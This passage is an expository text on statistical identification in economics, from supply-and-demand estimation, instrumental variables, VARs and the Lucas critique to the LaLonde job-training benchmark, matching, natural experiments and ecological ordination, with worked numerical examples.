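Economists ran into a problem similar to psychologists' disagreement about unobserved factors, even though prices and quantities can be observed. Early in the twentieth century, they began fitting lines to yearly records of a good's price and the quantity sold, and called the lines demand curves. A demand curve gives the quantity buyers would take at each price, and a supply curve gives the quantity sellers would offer. The recorded price is roughly the one at which the two quantities are equal. Working (1927), in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*, pointed out that a fitted line may approximate either curve, depending on how much each one shifts, so its slope may not be the slope of demand.

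### A fitted line that matches neither curve

Suppose that a market works as follows:

q = 10 − p + u (demand)

q = 2 + p + v (supply)

Here q is the quantity, p is the price, and u and v are independent shocks that average zero, such as changes in buyers' incomes and in sellers' costs. Solving the two equations gives

p = 4 + (u − v)/2 and q = 6 + (u + v)/2

A demand shock moves price and quantity in the same direction, and a supply shock moves them in opposite directions. If the shocks have variances σu² and σv², the covariance of p and q is (σu² − σv²)/4 and the variance of p is (σu² + σv²)/4. Regressing q on p therefore gives a slope of

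(σu² − σv²) / (σu² + σv²)

If only supply moves, the points lie along the demand curve and the fitted slope is −1, and if only demand moves, they lie along the supply curve and the slope is +1. If both move, the slope lies between these values. With σu² = 3 and σv² = 1 it is 0.5, which is the slope of neither curve. It is still useful for forecasting, because in years when the price is one unit above average, the quantity is on average half a unit above average. But if the government set the price one unit higher, buyers would buy one unit less.

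According to Lewbel, the economist Philip Wright was apparently the first to recognize the problem. In 1915 he pointed out that a supposed demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upward, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. In the late nineteenth century Robert Giffen had reported that English wheat consumption rose when the price rose, and textbooks made such "Giffen goods" well known. In *Giffen's Good*, Brunt went back to Giffen's data and attributed this result to the same mistake. Brunt found that when the demand curve was identified correctly, demand clearly fell as the price rose.

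A longer record wouldn't determine the demand and supply curves. If the shocks are normal, a market with demand q = 7 − 0.25p + u′ and supply q = 1.5p + v′, where the shocks are again independent, can produce exactly the same distribution of prices and quantities as the original market. But a new tax of 1 per unit, paid by buyers on top of the price, would reduce the quantity by 0.5 in the original market and by only 0.21 in the other.

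### A variable that shifts only supply

Now suppose that rainfall, z, helps the crop and has no connection with the other shocks, so supply becomes q = 2 + p + z + v. The solution is then

p = 4 + (u − v − z)/2 and q = 6 + (u + v + z)/2

An extra unit of rain (z) lowers the price (p) by 0.5 and raises the quantity (q) by 0.5. Since rain affects buyers only through the price, the slope of demand is 0.5/(−0.5) = −1. To estimate this slope from data, the analyst divides the covariance of z and q by the covariance of z and p. This method is called instrumental variables, and z is the instrument. The analyst can't use rain to estimate the slope of supply, which would require a variable that shifts only demand.

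The method first appeared in an appendix to a 1928 book by Philip Wright. One historian suspected that Wright's son Sewall, a geneticist, had invented it. But Lewbel cites a statistical analysis of writing style which concluded that Philip wrote the appendix and used an estimator that Sewall had developed.

Economists call the assumption that rain doesn't appear in the demand equation an exclusion restriction. The analyst sets rain's coefficient in that equation to zero in advance, as in confirmatory factor analysis, and with a single instrument can't test this assumption against the data. Suppose that buyers who see good rain expect a lower price later and put off some purchases, so that each unit of rain reduces demand by 0.2. Each unit of rain then lowers the price by 0.6 and raises the quantity by 0.4, and the ratio of the quantity change to the price change is −0.67 instead of −1.

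With two instruments, the analyst gets two estimates of the same slope. If they differ by more than chance allows, either at least one of the exclusions is wrong or the slope is not the same for everyone. Agreement is less conclusive, because both instruments could be wrong in the same way. Random assignment in an experiment can also serve as an instrument.

### Haavelmo's car

In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used the example of a car to explain why economists should want the demand equation even when a simpler fitted line forecasts well. Testing the car on a flat, dry road could reveal a very accurate relation between the pressure on the gas pedal and the car's top speed. That relation would be enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it wouldn't explain how the car works, and it could fail as soon as any part of the car changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would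 still hold after such a change. Haavelmo said that these laws have a high degree of autonomy, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch, and that the relation between pedal and speed has very little.

Suppose sellers in the original market become three times as responsive to price, so that supply is q = −6 + 3p + v. The demand equation stays the same, with a slope of −1. The slope of the fitted line changes from 0.5 to 2 because it depends on both equations. Haavelmo called a relation of this kind "confluent", meaning that it results from combining several others.

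Autonomy is a matter of degree. For Haavelmo, it depended on the share of conceivable economic structures under which the relation would still hold. Economists can't measure this statistically from data collected under a single structure, so finding autonomous relations takes knowledge of the economy and some guesswork, and Haavelmo called it an art. According to a remark in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans used the word a little differently, calling a relation autonomous if it could be moved from one model to another.

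Haavelmo also warned that past data can make the economy look too simple. A factor that could have a large influence may have had none on the recorded data because it hardly varied, and economists may then drop it from their equations. The interest rate on British current accounts was such a factor until banks began to pay interest in the 1980s.

### Structural and reduced-form parameters

The Cowles Commission, a research group based at the University of Chicago from 1939 to 1955, turned these ideas into a general method. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, credits it with much of what economists now understand by a causal parameter. A structural equation describes the behavior of one group, such as buyers, and its coefficients are structural parameters. The reduced form expresses each variable the market determines, here p and q, using only outside variables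 and shocks. In the example with rain, the structural parameters include the demand slope of −1, and the reduced-form parameters include −0.5 and 0.5, the effects of rain on price and quantity.

Heckman points out that structural and reduced-form parameters can both be causal but differ in what is held constant. One more unit of rain raises the quantity sold by 0.5 after the price has adjusted, but it would raise the quantity sellers offer by 1 if the price were held fixed. Ordinary regression can estimate the reduced form if the outside variables are unrelated to the shocks, but recovering the structural equations from it usually requires exclusion restrictions. Each equation must leave out at least one outside variable for every market-determined variable on its right-hand side.

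Which parameters an analyst needs depends on the question. To predict the effect of the first tax ever imposed on a good, the analyst needs the slopes of both the supply and demand curves. If the tax has often changed for reasons unrelated to the market, a regression of quantity on the tax gives the effect, −0.5, directly, without the slopes.

The Cowles economists modeled whole economies as well as single markets. According to Heckman, by the mid-1960s economists widely regarded their program as an intellectual success but an empirical failure.

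### Sims on "incredible" restrictions

Macroeconomists nevertheless went on to build models with many equations and exclusion restrictions. In *Macroeconomics and Reality*, Sims (1980) called the identification of these models "incredible", meaning that nobody could take it seriously.

One reason was that modelers had specified the equations one at a time. The same households decide how much to work, how much to spend and how much to keep in the bank, so a variable that affects one of these decisions belongs in principle in the equations for all of them. Modelers also had no good reason for treating many variables as determined outside the economy. One version of the FRB-MIT model of the US economy treated more than 90 variables this way. Some, such as the Federal Reserve's discount rate, were policy decisions that partly respond to the economy. Others, such as farm prices, were variables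 the modelers didn't want to explain.

Expectations make it harder to find a variable that affects only supply or only demand. The temperature in Brazil affects the coffee harvest and not Americans' taste for coffee, but it can still shift American demand, because Americans who read about a frost may stockpile coffee before the price rises. Temperature may therefore not be a valid instrument for estimating that demand. Christiano (2012) uses this example to summarize why Sims found it incredible that a variable could matter to only one side of a market. The example is less convincing for goods that buyers can't store, such as fresh fish. Sims also allowed that the problem could be solved by assuming that frost affects demand only through the best available forecast of the price. This requires assumptions about how people forecast, and it fails if the forecast hardly varies, because people's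 response to it then can't be estimated from the data.

Sims argued that the restrictions made the big models unsuitable for testing economic theories, but he didn't conclude that the models were useless. Even false restrictions can improve forecasts, because they leave fewer coefficients to estimate.

The alternative he proposed was the vector autoregression, or VAR, which regresses every variable on the past values of all the variables:

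yₜ = A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₖyₜ₋ₖ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the list of variables in period t, the A's are tables of coefficients, and eₜ contains the surprises, the parts of yₜ that the past doesn't predict. Economists choose the variables and the number of past periods, but they don't use theory to set any of the coefficients to zero, as Cooley and LeRoy explain in *Atheoretical Macroeconometrics*. Sims fitted one VAR to quarterly American data for 1949–75 and another to West German data for 1958–76. Each used six variables (money, output, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices) and four past quarters, which gives 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 coefficients.

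Because Sims did not assume that any coefficients were zero, he could test what other economists had taken for granted. They often estimated equations for wages and prices as if wages and prices had no effect on the rest of the economy, and his tests decisively rejected this assumption in both countries. Unemployment was also unimportant in the wage equations, although economists usually gave it a central place there.

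### Rotation in vector autoregressions

Sims did not try to interpret the 144 coefficients one by one, since those on successive quarters tended to swing up and down and each variable fed back into the others. Instead, he traced how all six variables would move in the quarters after a typical shock. To do this, he first had to separate the six equations' correlated prediction errors into uncorrelated shocks.

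Write the surprises as e = Bε, where the shocks ε are uncorrelated with variances of 1, and B contains the immediate effect of each shock on each variable. The data determine the covariances of the surprises, Σ, and for any orthogonal Q,

Σ = BBᵀ = (BQ)(BQ)ᵀ

This is the indeterminacy that Thurstone faced with factor axes. Each Q implies different shocks with different effects, but the same forecasts. With six variables there are 15 free angles, and Sims fixed them by ordering the variables as listed above. Within the quarter, a money shock could affect every variable, but an import-price shock could affect only import prices. This ordering sets 15 entries of B to zero. Sims wrote that there was no unique best way to do it.

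The original market, with σu² = 3 and σv² = 1, shows how much the order can matter. The surprises in price and quantity each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. All three rows of this table reproduce those numbers:

| | First shock: effect on price, quantity | Second shock: effect on price, quantity |
|---|---|---|
| True demand and supply shocks | 0.87, 0.87 | −0.50, 0.50 |
| Price placed first | 1.00, 0.50 | 0, 0.87 |
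| Quantity placed first | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.87, 0 |

An economist who puts price first would report a "price shock" and a "quantity shock", neither of which is the demand shock or the supply shock. Reading them as demand and supply shocks would mean assuming that buyers are infinitely sensitive to price if price comes first, or that they ignore price if quantity comes first. An order can be reasonable when one variable responds late, but establishing that it does again requires outside knowledge.

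So VARs avoid incredible zeros in the A's, but causal conclusions from them still depend on zeros or other restrictions in B. Leamer (1985) accepted that VARs are useful for forecasting and description. He questioned whether they were an alternative to the Cowles approach, since VAR researchers said they used little theory but still drew causal conclusions, such as that a more predictable money supply would have had little real effect. Showing that one variable helps to predict another isn't enough for such a conclusion. In Heckman's example, firms foresee prices perfectly and invest accordingly, so investment predicts future prices even though the prices determine investment.

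### Sign restrictions and hidden assumptions

Economists are often more confident about the direction of an effect than about an assumption that some effect is zero. They can require that a demand shock moves price and quantity in the same direction and that a supply shock moves them in opposite directions. In the example, these restrictions rule out most rotations but leave a 60-degree range, with the two orderings at its ends. The supply slope must lie between 0.5 and 2, but the demand slope can be any negative number.

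This is set identification, in which the data and the assumptions narrow a parameter to a set of values but not to a single value. The set can still be informative, and here it implies that a tax of 1 per unit would reduce the quantity by at most 0.58. Lewbel notes that Frisch may have given the first example of set identification, in 1934, for regressions with mismeasured variables.

Researchers usually want a single estimate, so many draw rotations at random by computer, keep those with the right signs, and report the median and spread of the results. Baumeister and Hamilton (2015), in *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information*, show that a uniform prior, which makes all rotations equally likely, still favors some values of the quantities economists care about over others, and that its influence doesn't vanish as the sample grows.

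In the example, spreading the angle evenly over the 60 degrees gives a median demand slope of −1 and a 68% probability that the slope lies between −2 and 0. Every negative slope fits the data equally well, so the preference for some slopes over others comes entirely from the way the computer drew the angles. The median equals the true slope only by luck. If the true slope were −0.25, as in the other market with the same data, the procedure would still give a median of −1.

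The hidden prior also depends on how many variables the model has, though that number is no basis for beliefs about monetary policy. Before any sign restrictions, a uniform rotation in a two-variable VAR makes very large immediate effects the most likely. With three variables every possible size is equally likely, and with more than three, effects near zero are the most likely.

Baumeister and Hamilton (2020), in *Advances in Using Vector Autoregressions to Estimate Structural Magnitudes*, describe traditional identification as a claim to exact prior knowledge. They recommend admitting that such knowledge is imperfect and using Bayesian methods to account for the uncertainty. In the example, an economist could state a range of plausible demand slopes, based on other studies, and say how confident they are in it. The answer would still depend on the prior, but other economists could see the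 prior and dispute it. If the shocks are independent and non-normal, independent component analysis could also find Q from the data, though someone would still have to work out which shock is which.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas asked whether each coefficient in a macroeconomic model would stay the same after a change of policy. This problem would remain even if economists had identified and estimated every coefficient correctly. The model's equations describe what people decide to do, and sensible decisions depend on what people expect. A new policy changes what it makes sense to expect, so it also changes the coefficients.

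His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. Lucas imagined sellers who see the price of their own product but not prices in general. When their price rises, they can't tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are going up, so they produce a little more. Suppose that inflation averages 2% and that output rises above normal by 0.5% for every percentage point of inflation above that. An economist would fit

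output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1

and might advise the government that 6% inflation would keep output 2% above normal. But once sellers expect 6%, the equation becomes 0.5 × inflation − 3, and output returns to normal.

The slope can change as well. In Lucas's model it is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. When the two variances are equal, this fraction is 0.5. A more erratic policy that tripled σ² would reduce it to 0.25, because sellers would learn to attribute price rises to inflation.

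Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how tax credits affect investment, assuming that firms regard a credit as permanent. But governments often use such credits as a temporary stimulus, and firms then hurry to invest before the credit ends. Lucas calculated that a frequent but short-lived credit could have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio was about 4.5, though he expected that slower adjustment by firms would lower it somewhat.

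Lucas praised the models as short-term forecasting tools. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting the constants, so gradual changes did little harm. He denied that this success showed anything about the effects of a new policy.

### The structural modelers' defense

Lucas's remedy was to model how the coefficients depend on the policy rule. Economists who followed him tried to estimate parameters of preferences and technology, such as how willing people are to postpone spending or how much output an extra machine adds. They then calculated how people with those preferences would behave under each policy, usually assuming that people forecast as well as the available information allows. In the Phillips curve example, one would estimate how strongly sellers respond to a price rise that they believe is specific to their product, and work out the slope from that. Economists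 can use this approach to make predictions about policies that nobody has tried, and its assumptions are clear enough for others to test and reject.

Heckman wrote in 1999 that the record of structural models was "at best, mixed", and that economic data had not yielded many stable structural parameters. Parameters meant to describe preferences can still change. Haavelmo had already considered buyers who revise their plans each time they act on them, because their new situation changes how they see things. The prices and quantities observed from such buyers don't lie on a fixed demand curve, so there is no slope for an instrument to recover.

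Lucas's argument also applies to his own remedy. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits this point to Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon. If a government might change its policy rule, people who forecast well will allow for that before it happens. Their behavior under the old rule already reflects what they think might replace it, so an economist can't treat the change as a complete surprise followed by a rule everyone believes will last forever.

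Sims accepted the logic of the Lucas critique but thought it applied to few practical decisions. Policymakers more often compare a few possible paths for interest rates or spending, while pursuing the same goals, than choose a new rule. A reduced form fitted to past data can help with that comparison. This is a reasonable defense of using reduced forms for small, familiar changes, but it doesn't cover a change in goals.

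How much the coefficients change in practice has to be measured. Some Keynesian economists doubted that changes of policy regime explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and tried to test whether behavior had shifted as Lucas's argument implied. In the British money-demand models that used the difference between two interest rates, the coefficients remained stable after a change in the law.

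## Job-training data: checking regression estimates against an experiment

Economists who estimate the effect of a policy from survey data usually can't check their answer, because nobody knows the true effect. A job-training program that had used random assignment provided a known answer to check against. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, replaced the experiment's control group with people from ordinary surveys and applied the regressions that economists normally used to evaluate such programs. Many of the regressions did not reproduce the experimental result.

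### Leamer on unreported regressions

Three years earlier, in "Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics", Edward Leamer had complained that readers couldn't judge a published regression without knowing how many others the researcher had tried. An economist might fit dozens of equations with different control variables and publish the one that looked best. But the usual significance tests assume that the researcher chose the equation before seeing the data. If a variable has no effect and a researcher runs 20 independent tests of it at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Regressions on the same data are not independent, so the real chance is usually lower, but a reader who sees only the final equation can't work it out.

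LaLonde quotes Leamer, who wanted economists to report "the range of inferences generated by a range of models". In Leamer's example, the same data could suggest that executions prevent murders or that they encourage them, depending on which control variables a researcher considered essential. Readers who see the whole range know how much the conclusion depends on the researcher's beliefs.

But the range covers only the models the researcher thought of. If all of them leave out the same important variable, the estimates can agree closely and still be wrong. LaLonde's alternative was to compare estimates with the results of an experiment.

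### The Supported Work experiment

In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration gave people with very poor job prospects a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months. They worked in small crews, for example at a gas station or a printing shop, met often with a counselor, and then had to find regular jobs. The program admitted women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. At ten sites, the organizers randomly assigned 6,616 applicants to the program or to a control group that received no help from it. In 1982 dollars, which LaLonde uses throughout, the program cost $9,100 for each woman on welfare and about $6,800 for each other trainee.

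LaLonde analyzed the women on welfare separately from the men in the other groups. Trainees and controls had earned almost the same in 1975, before the training. In 1979 the female trainees earned $4,670 on average and the female controls $3,819, a difference of $851 (standard error $307). In 1978 the male trainees earned $5,976 on average and the male controls $5,090, a difference of $886 (standard error $476). The experimental benchmark for men is therefore not clearly different from zero. Calónico and Smith (2015), in *The Women of the National Supported Work Demonstration*, cite later administrative records that show lasting gains for the women and none for the men.

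LaLonde took his substitute control groups from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS), with the CPS data matched to Social Security records. He used large samples and smaller subsets that looked more like the trainees. The men in the large PSID sample earned an average of $19,056 in 1975, about six times as much as the male trainees.

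The table shows the estimated effect of training on yearly earnings, in dollars, with the experimental controls and with the two large survey samples:

| Method | Men: controls | Men: PSID | Men: CPS | Women: controls | Women: PSID | Women: CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in earnings after training | 886 | −15,578 | −8,870 | 851 | −3,357 | −3,363 |
| Same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | 798 | −8,067 | −4,416 | 861 | −2,143 | −2,650 |
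| Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | 847 | 425 | 1,714 | 833 | 3,097 | 3,578 |
| Same, adjusted for age | 856 | −749 | 195 | 883 | 2,657 | 3,501 |
| Adjusted for 1975 earnings, age, schooling and race | 802 | −2,119 | −1,102 | 864 | 1,354 | 1,127 |
| Adjusted for all observed variables | 662 | −1,228 | −805 | 854 | 2,097 | 1,041 |

The choice of method hardly matters with the experimental controls, because random assignment made the groups similar. When survey samples replace those controls, the estimates for men range from a loss of $15,578 to a gain of $1,714. Adjusting for earlier earnings helps a lot, but most of the estimates are still too low for men and too high for women.

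The third row uses difference in differences, which compares how much each group's earnings grew. The male trainees' earnings rose by $2,910 between 1975 and 1978 and the PSID men's by about $2,486, so the estimated effect of training is roughly $425. This method removes any fixed difference between the groups, but not the effect of temporary bad luck. The male trainees' earnings had halved in the year before they joined, and some of them would probably have recovered without training.

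LaLonde also tried a two-step method that James Heckman had developed for cases where unobserved traits, such as motivation, affect both who enrolls and how much they earn. The first step models enrollment, and the second adds a term to the earnings regression to estimate the influence of those traits. To separate this term from the effect of training, the analyst needs a variable that affects enrollment but not earnings, or has to assume that the errors are jointly normal. The results were generally closer to the benchmarks, but for men they still ranged from −$1,333 to $213. Calónico and Smith criticize one of LaLonde's variables, living in a metropolitan area, because nobody who lived elsewhere was in the program.

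### When specification tests mislead

An economist without the experiment could have rejected many of these estimates. Training can't change what people earned before it began, so a method that finds an "effect" on 1975 earnings has not made the groups comparable. Economists now call this check a placebo test. Even after adjusting for age, schooling and race, the male trainees earned $7,624 less than the PSID men in 1975.

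But the test rejected one nearly correct estimate and passed a very wrong one. When LaLonde compared the female trainees with PSID women who had received welfare in 1975, the adjusted difference in 1979 earnings was $870, which was within $19 of the benchmark only because the estimate's errors happened to cancel. The same method found a difference of −$1,515 in 1975, so a careful economist would have discarded the estimate.

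The estimate that passed used a smaller comparison group, women on welfare who were not working when the PSID interviewed them in 1976. Their 1975 earnings were within about $100 of the trainees', and seven methods gave effects between $2,915 and $3,145. By these tests the group was as good as the experimental controls, but its estimates were about 3.5 times the true benchmark. Leamer's remedy would not have exposed the error either, because the estimates barely changed from one method to another. Calónico and Smith object to this group because random assignment had already begun in January 1976, so being out of work that year was partly an outcome. Leaving out women who had found jobs lowers the comparison group's later earnings and makes training look more effective.

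Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that specification tests could still eliminate the worst methods. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) says this idea had limited influence because it gave no clear way to choose among the remaining methods. Those methods fitted the data reasonably well but rested on different assumptions about who enrolled.

### Matching trainees with similar people

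Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, came much closer to the experimental result for men by comparing trainees only with similar men. Most men in the surveys were very different from the trainees, and a regression fitted mainly to men with steady jobs can poorly predict what an unemployed dropout would earn.

They measured similarity by the propensity score,

p(X) = Pr(T = 1 | X)

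which is the probability that a person with characteristics X is a trainee (T = 1) and not a member of the survey sample. It is rarely possible to find someone who matches a trainee on ten characteristics at once. But Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin had proved in 1983 that trainees and non-trainees with the same propensity score have the same distribution of those characteristics. An analyst can therefore compare each trainee's earnings with those of survey members who have a similar score, and average the differences over all trainees.

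This average equals the effect of training only if, among people with the same X, enrollment is unrelated to what they would have earned without the program. This assumption is called unconfoundedness. Unlike linear regression, matching doesn't assume that earnings vary linearly with X, but a missing variable can bias either method.

Dehejia and Wahba wanted a longer earnings history, so they kept only the 185 trainees and 260 controls whose 1974 earnings they could establish. The experimental benchmark for this subset was $1,794. They discarded 12,611 of the 15,992 CPS men and 1,333 of the 2,490 PSID men because these men's propensity scores were lower than any trainee's. Ordinary regressions on the full survey samples gave $731 and $972, while matching and grouping by propensity score gave between $1,473 and $1,774.

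Some of these comparisons rested on very few people. In the PSID comparison, more than half of the trainees had propensity scores above 0.8, but only seven PSID men did. The results also depended on the extra year of earnings, 1974. When Dehejia and Wahba left it out, one PSID estimate fell from $1,608 to −$869.

### The dispute over matching

Smith and Todd (2003), in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, found that the matching estimates were highly sensitive to the variables in the propensity score and to which men were included in the sample. Matching combined with difference in differences did best in their analysis. They attributed its success to removing differences between the groups that stayed constant over time, such as the trainees and survey members living in different places and the two datasets measuring earnings differently.

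Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that Smith and Todd had reused scores designed for another sample. Dehejia argued that the analyst should design a new score for each pair of groups and choose it by checking whether it balances their characteristics, without looking at later earnings. With new scores, the estimates for LaLonde's original men were $880 and $863, against a benchmark of $886. For a smaller group that Smith and Todd had selected, they were $2,705 and $2,711, against a benchmark of $2,717. The standard errors are about $800 to $1,500, so much of the agreement within $25 is luck, even if the method is sound.

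Dehejia's sensitivity check supports this reading. When he applied to each sample the scores designed for the others, the estimates ranged from −$1,419 to $247 for LaLonde's men and from $1,283 to $1,991 for the Dehejia–Wahba men. He concluded that a careful researcher would trust matching only for the Dehejia–Wahba men, and that the method had correctly shown where it was unreliable. The check is a useful safeguard, but stable estimates also made LaLonde's misleading group of women look convincing.

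Imbens and Xu applied modern methods, including some based on machine learning, to the Dehejia–Wahba men. After they removed people who had no close counterpart in the other group, most methods gave similar estimates. With the CPS, the estimates clustered around the experimental benchmark of $1,911 for the remaining trainees. With the PSID, the benchmark was $306 and the estimates were all negative, but they were too imprecise to differ from the benchmark by a statistically significant amount. Most estimates for LaLonde's original men were also negative.

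Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test by treating 1975 earnings as the outcome and adjusting for the other variables, including 1974 earnings. The experimental data correctly showed almost no effect, but every method found a large negative "effect" with both surveys. A researcher without the experiment would therefore have had little reason to trust the main CPS estimates. Those estimates could still be right, because they also adjust for 1975 earnings, which may remove the bias. Imbens and Xu contrast this with a study of Massachusetts lottery winners, which had data on six years of earnings before the win and passed its placebo tests.

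Results for women were better. LaLonde's data on them had disappeared, so Calónico and Smith rebuilt the samples from the raw surveys. In the rebuilt data, a plain regression that adjusted for earlier earnings came within $200 of the experimental result, compared with a gap of about $500 to $700 in LaLonde's version. Their PSID samples were somewhat larger than LaLonde's, for reasons they could not fully establish. The method may therefore work well where selection into a program is mild, but the error changed noticeably with a modest change in the data. In another field, Wilde and Hollister (2007), in *How Close Is Close Enough?*, checked matching against an experiment on class size, asked whether it would have led to the wrong decision, and found that it performed poorly.

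### Snow's fieldwork on cholera

The statistician David Freedman argued in *Statistical Models and Shoe Leather* (1991) that statistical technique can rarely replace good design, relevant data and testing predictions in a variety of settings. His example of good practice was the work of John Snow, a London doctor who showed in the 1850s that contaminated water spread cholera.

Two companies supplied water to the same streets in south London. In 1852 one, the Lambeth Company, moved its intake up the Thames, away from the city's sewage. The other, Southwark and Vauxhall, kept drawing water downstream. Neighbors of similar income and housing therefore drank different water, and many didn't know which company supplied them. During the 1854 epidemic, Snow went to the houses where people had died to find out who supplied the water. When residents couldn't tell him, he tested a sample for salt,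 because the downstream water contained much more of it.

Snow counted 1,263 deaths in the 40,046 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, or about 315 per 10,000 houses, and 98 deaths in the 26,107 supplied by Lambeth, or about 38 per 10,000. He needed no regression to interpret these numbers. In *Causality in the Time of Cholera*, Coleman later applied difference in differences and other modern methods to the same data and confirmed Snow's conclusion.

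Freedman contrasted this with a study that regressed cancer rates in neighborhoods around San Francisco on asbestos in the drinking water. The researchers reported a link with lung cancer in men, but they had no data on smoking and had fitted more than 200 equations. Their causal conclusion depended on assumptions about the form of the equation and the omitted variables, which they had done little to check. Freedman complained that regression users often treat such assumptions as a formality.

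Snow also had a much larger effect to detect. The death rates of the two companies' customers differed by a factor of more than eight, too much for moderate differences between the customers to explain. Supported Work raised earnings by about 20%, and a small difference between the groups could easily hide an effect of that size or be mistaken for one.

### Design-based econometrics

Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in 2010 that empirical economics had become much more credible since Leamer's complaint, mainly because of better research design. They thought Leamer's sensitivity analysis had played little part. Researchers who focus on design first ask why some people received a treatment and others didn't, then look for cases where the reason is unrelated to the outcome. They can run an experiment or, like Snow, find a natural experiment.

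A rule with a sharp cutoff is one source of natural experiments. Israeli schools, for example, had a maximum class size of 40, so a grade with 41 pupils had to form two classes of 20 and 21. Schools just above and just below the cutoff should otherwise be similar, so a jump in test scores at that point is evidence that class size affects scores. Researchers can check that the schools are similar by looking for jumps in parents' income or other characteristics at the same point.

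This makes the main assumption much easier to examine than the assumptions in a large regression model. But researchers can answer only the questions for which they find or create such a comparison.

### Local average treatment effects

Even a perfect lottery may reveal the effect for only some people. Suppose that a city offers training places by lottery. Of those who win, 60% enroll, and of those who lose, 20% find a similar course elsewhere. If winning never discourages anyone from training, the population consists of three groups:

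- 20% always-takers, who train whether they win or lose
- 40% never-takers, who don't train in either case
- 40% compliers, who train only if they win

Suppose that winners later earn $400 a year more than losers on average. If winning affects earnings only through training, it doesn't change the earnings of always-takers or never-takers, so the whole $400 must come from the compliers, who gain an average of $400/0.4 = $1,000 each. This is the same instrumental-variables calculation as in the crop market example, with the lottery in place of rain. Guido Imbens and Angrist showed in 1994 that, when effects differ between people, this calculation gives the average effect for compliers, which they called the local average treatment effect.

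A city that wants to make training compulsory needs to know more than the effect on compliers. If always-takers gain $3,000 and never-takers lose $500, the average effect of training everyone instead of no one is 0.2 × 3,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 500 = $800. The lottery can't be used to estimate the effects on always-takers or never-takers. It also doesn't show exactly who the compliers are, because a winner who enrolls may be an always-taker. A different instrument, such as free bus passes, would move a different group into training and could give a different estimate, and both estimates could be correct.

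Angus Deaton objected that researchers who work this way let the choice of instrument determine what they estimate. He thought that economists were doing this without first deciding what they wanted to know, and then declaring that whatever they found was what they had wanted. Imbens replied that a credible answer for some people is better than no credible answer. That is a good reason to report the estimate, but it doesn't justify applying it to everyone else.

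The effect measured in the Supported Work experiment varies widely with the men included, from $886 for LaLonde's sample to $1,794 for Dehejia and Wahba's subset and $2,717 for Smith and Todd's. Some of this variation is chance, but Dehejia and Wahba report that the effect was higher for men who joined early or had been unemployed beforehand. The experiment also can't show what would happen if the government offered such jobs to millions of people, who might then compete with one another for the same regular jobs.

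Heckman made a broader criticism of the natural-experiment movement. Its researchers often define the causal effect by the instrument they happen to have, and don't state clearly what the effect would mean in an economic model. Nothing then connects the effect of one program on one group to the effect of another program on another group. Such work can evaluate existing policies, but the Cowles economists had wanted to predict the effects of new ones. Those predictions require structural parameters, which in turn require the assumptions that Sims had found incredible.

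Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin combined the two approaches in a 2006 study of a Mexican program that paid poor families to keep their children in school. They fitted a structural model to families that had not received the payments, used it to predict the program's effect, and compared the prediction with the result of a randomized experiment. The prediction was reasonably close, so they used the model to predict the effects of payment schedules that nobody had tried.

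## Vegetation surveys: axes that the method creates

A vegetation survey produces a table with a row for each site and a column for each plant species. Ecologists reduce this table to two or three axes with a family of methods called ordination. Each site gets a score on each axis, so sites with similar plants lie close together on a plot. The ecologist then names the axes after environmental gradients such as soil moisture. This resembles the factor analysis of mental tests, with sites in place of people and species in place of tests. Ecologists have an advantage, because they can go back to a site and measure its moisture. But a standard ordination can produce two clear axes when only one gradient exists.

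### Goodall's survey of the Mallee

In *Objective methods for the classification of vegetation. III*, Goodall (1954) applied factor analysis to the percentage of ground covered by each of 14 plant species in the Victorian Mallee, a dry region of southeastern Australia. At most five uncorrelated factors were needed to describe how the species varied together, and Goodall interpreted the two most important as changes in the vegetation between ridges and valleys. Less common species also correlated highly with these factors, which is better support than the loadings alone because those species were not used to determine the factors.

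Goodall used factor scores to treat vegetation as varying continuously, rather than sorting it into separate communities, and also to test whether such communities existed. The result depended on plot size. Plots of 1.28 hectares showed no evidence of more than one continuously varying population, but most plots of 25 square meters clearly belonged to either a ridge community or a valley community.

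Palmer, in *Ordination Methods*, credits Goodall with introducing the word "ordination" to ecology, as a name for principal components analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the species' abundances that varies most between sites, for weights of a fixed overall size. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components.

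### Species that replace one another

Principal components analysis in effect fits a straight line to each species, so that its abundance steadily rises or falls along each axis. As ter Braak and Prentice explain in *A Theory of Gradient Analysis*, that may be reasonable over a short stretch of a gradient. Over a longer stretch, most species are commonest at some optimum and become rarer on both sides of it. A common model is

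log y = a − (x − u)² / (2t²)

where y is the species' abundance, x is the position on the gradient, u is the optimum, t is the species' tolerance for other conditions, and a sets the height of the peak.

The invented table below lists seven sites from dry to wet. Each site has three of nine species, and one species replaces another at each step toward wetter ground. The last two columns give the sites' scores on the first two principal components, scaled to a variance of 1.

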